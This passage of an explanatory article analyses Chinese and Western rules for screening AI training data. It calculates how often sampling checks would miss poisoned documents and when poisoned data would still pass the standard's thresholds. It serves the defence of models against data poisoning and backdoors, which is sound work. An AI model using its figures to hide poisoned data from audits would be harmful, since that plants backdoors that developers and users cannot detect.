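The standard separately requires companies to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and remove any they find, but it doesn't specify a method.

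The rules for human annotators are stricter than the 5 per cent limit. Staff must check a sample from every batch of ordinary annotated data, and a single illegal or harmful item invalidates the batch. A second person must approve every item of data meant to make the model safer. These rules make it harder for one dishonest contractor to poison the data, if the reviewer can recognise the poison.

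### What a sample of 4,000 can find

Both documents also include tests of the training data as a whole. In the manual test, inspectors check at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96 per cent must be free of the listed problems. In the technical test, keywords and classifiers are used to check at least 10 per cent of the data, and at least 98 per cent must pass. The 2024 document applies these figures to the whole corpus. The 2025 standard applies them separately to text, images, audio and video, but puts them in an appendix of reference methods.

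A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate a common problem accurately, but not to find a rare one. If a share p of the data is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n items contains no poison is

(1 − p)^n

If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, p is 0.025 per cent. A sample of 4,000 would contain one poisoned document on average, and none about 37 per cent of the time. Inspectors would have to read about 12,000 documents for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

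The data would still pass if inspectors drew one poisoned item, because the 96 per cent pass rate allows 160 bad items in the sample. The table is based on the assumption that inspectors recognise every poisoned item and that nothing else is wrong with the data.

| Share poisoned | Average number in the sample | Chance of none in the sample | Chance that the data passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.04 | 96% | Almost 100% |
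| 0.025% | 1 | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 40 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| 3% | 120 | Almost 0% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 200 | Almost 0% | 0.2% |

The 3 per cent of poison that badly damaged the spam filter in Koh and colleagues' experiments would pass this test even if the inspectors spotted every poisoned item. An alert inspector who found 120 strange items would presumably investigate anyway, but would not have to under the pass rate.

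The technical test covers far more data. In a corpus of a million documents, it would check at least 100,000, almost certainly including some of the 250 poisoned ones (about 25 on average). But these would be hard to recognise, because the classifiers look for the listed kinds of content. The pass rate would also allow 2,000 failures in a sample of 100,000.

Testing each source separately might not help either. Even if one supplier hid all 250 documents in a delivery of 10,000, the poisoned share would be 2.5 per cent, half the limit.

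### What each approach can catch

The agencies' advice and the Chinese test would give different results for several kinds of source. The table shows the results if a developer follows the agencies' advice by comparing each source with its own past data.

| Problem | Agencies' advice | China's test |
|---|---|---|
| An employee alters a stored file | Hashes and signed records reveal it | Misses it unless the new content is of a listed kind and common enough |
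| A source's illegal content jumps from 0.5% to 4% | A comparison with earlier batches can reveal it | The source passes |
| A source has had 8% illegal content since its first batch | The comparison shows no change | The source fails if the sample is large enough |
| A supplier hides 250 fluent poisoned documents in a million | Probably missed | Probably missed |

An advantage of China's fixed limit over a baseline is that a source cannot shift it by sending bad data for months. A developer could borrow the method without the political categories, by testing a fixed number of items from every source for the faults that matter to its own model. An outsider could easily audit the result, whereas nobody can say whether a company has done enough "anomaly detection". However, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the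 stricter measures are, given intense competition and rapid development in China's AI industry.

A companion standard could make China's records more useful against poisoning. *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), a draft from the same two Chinese bodies, lists data poisoning among the risks. It would require companies to attach a web address, supplier or user identity to every item, and to record which model generated any synthetic data. With these records, a company could run IBM's test on each source, although the draft does not call for this. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy when it published its translation of the draft.
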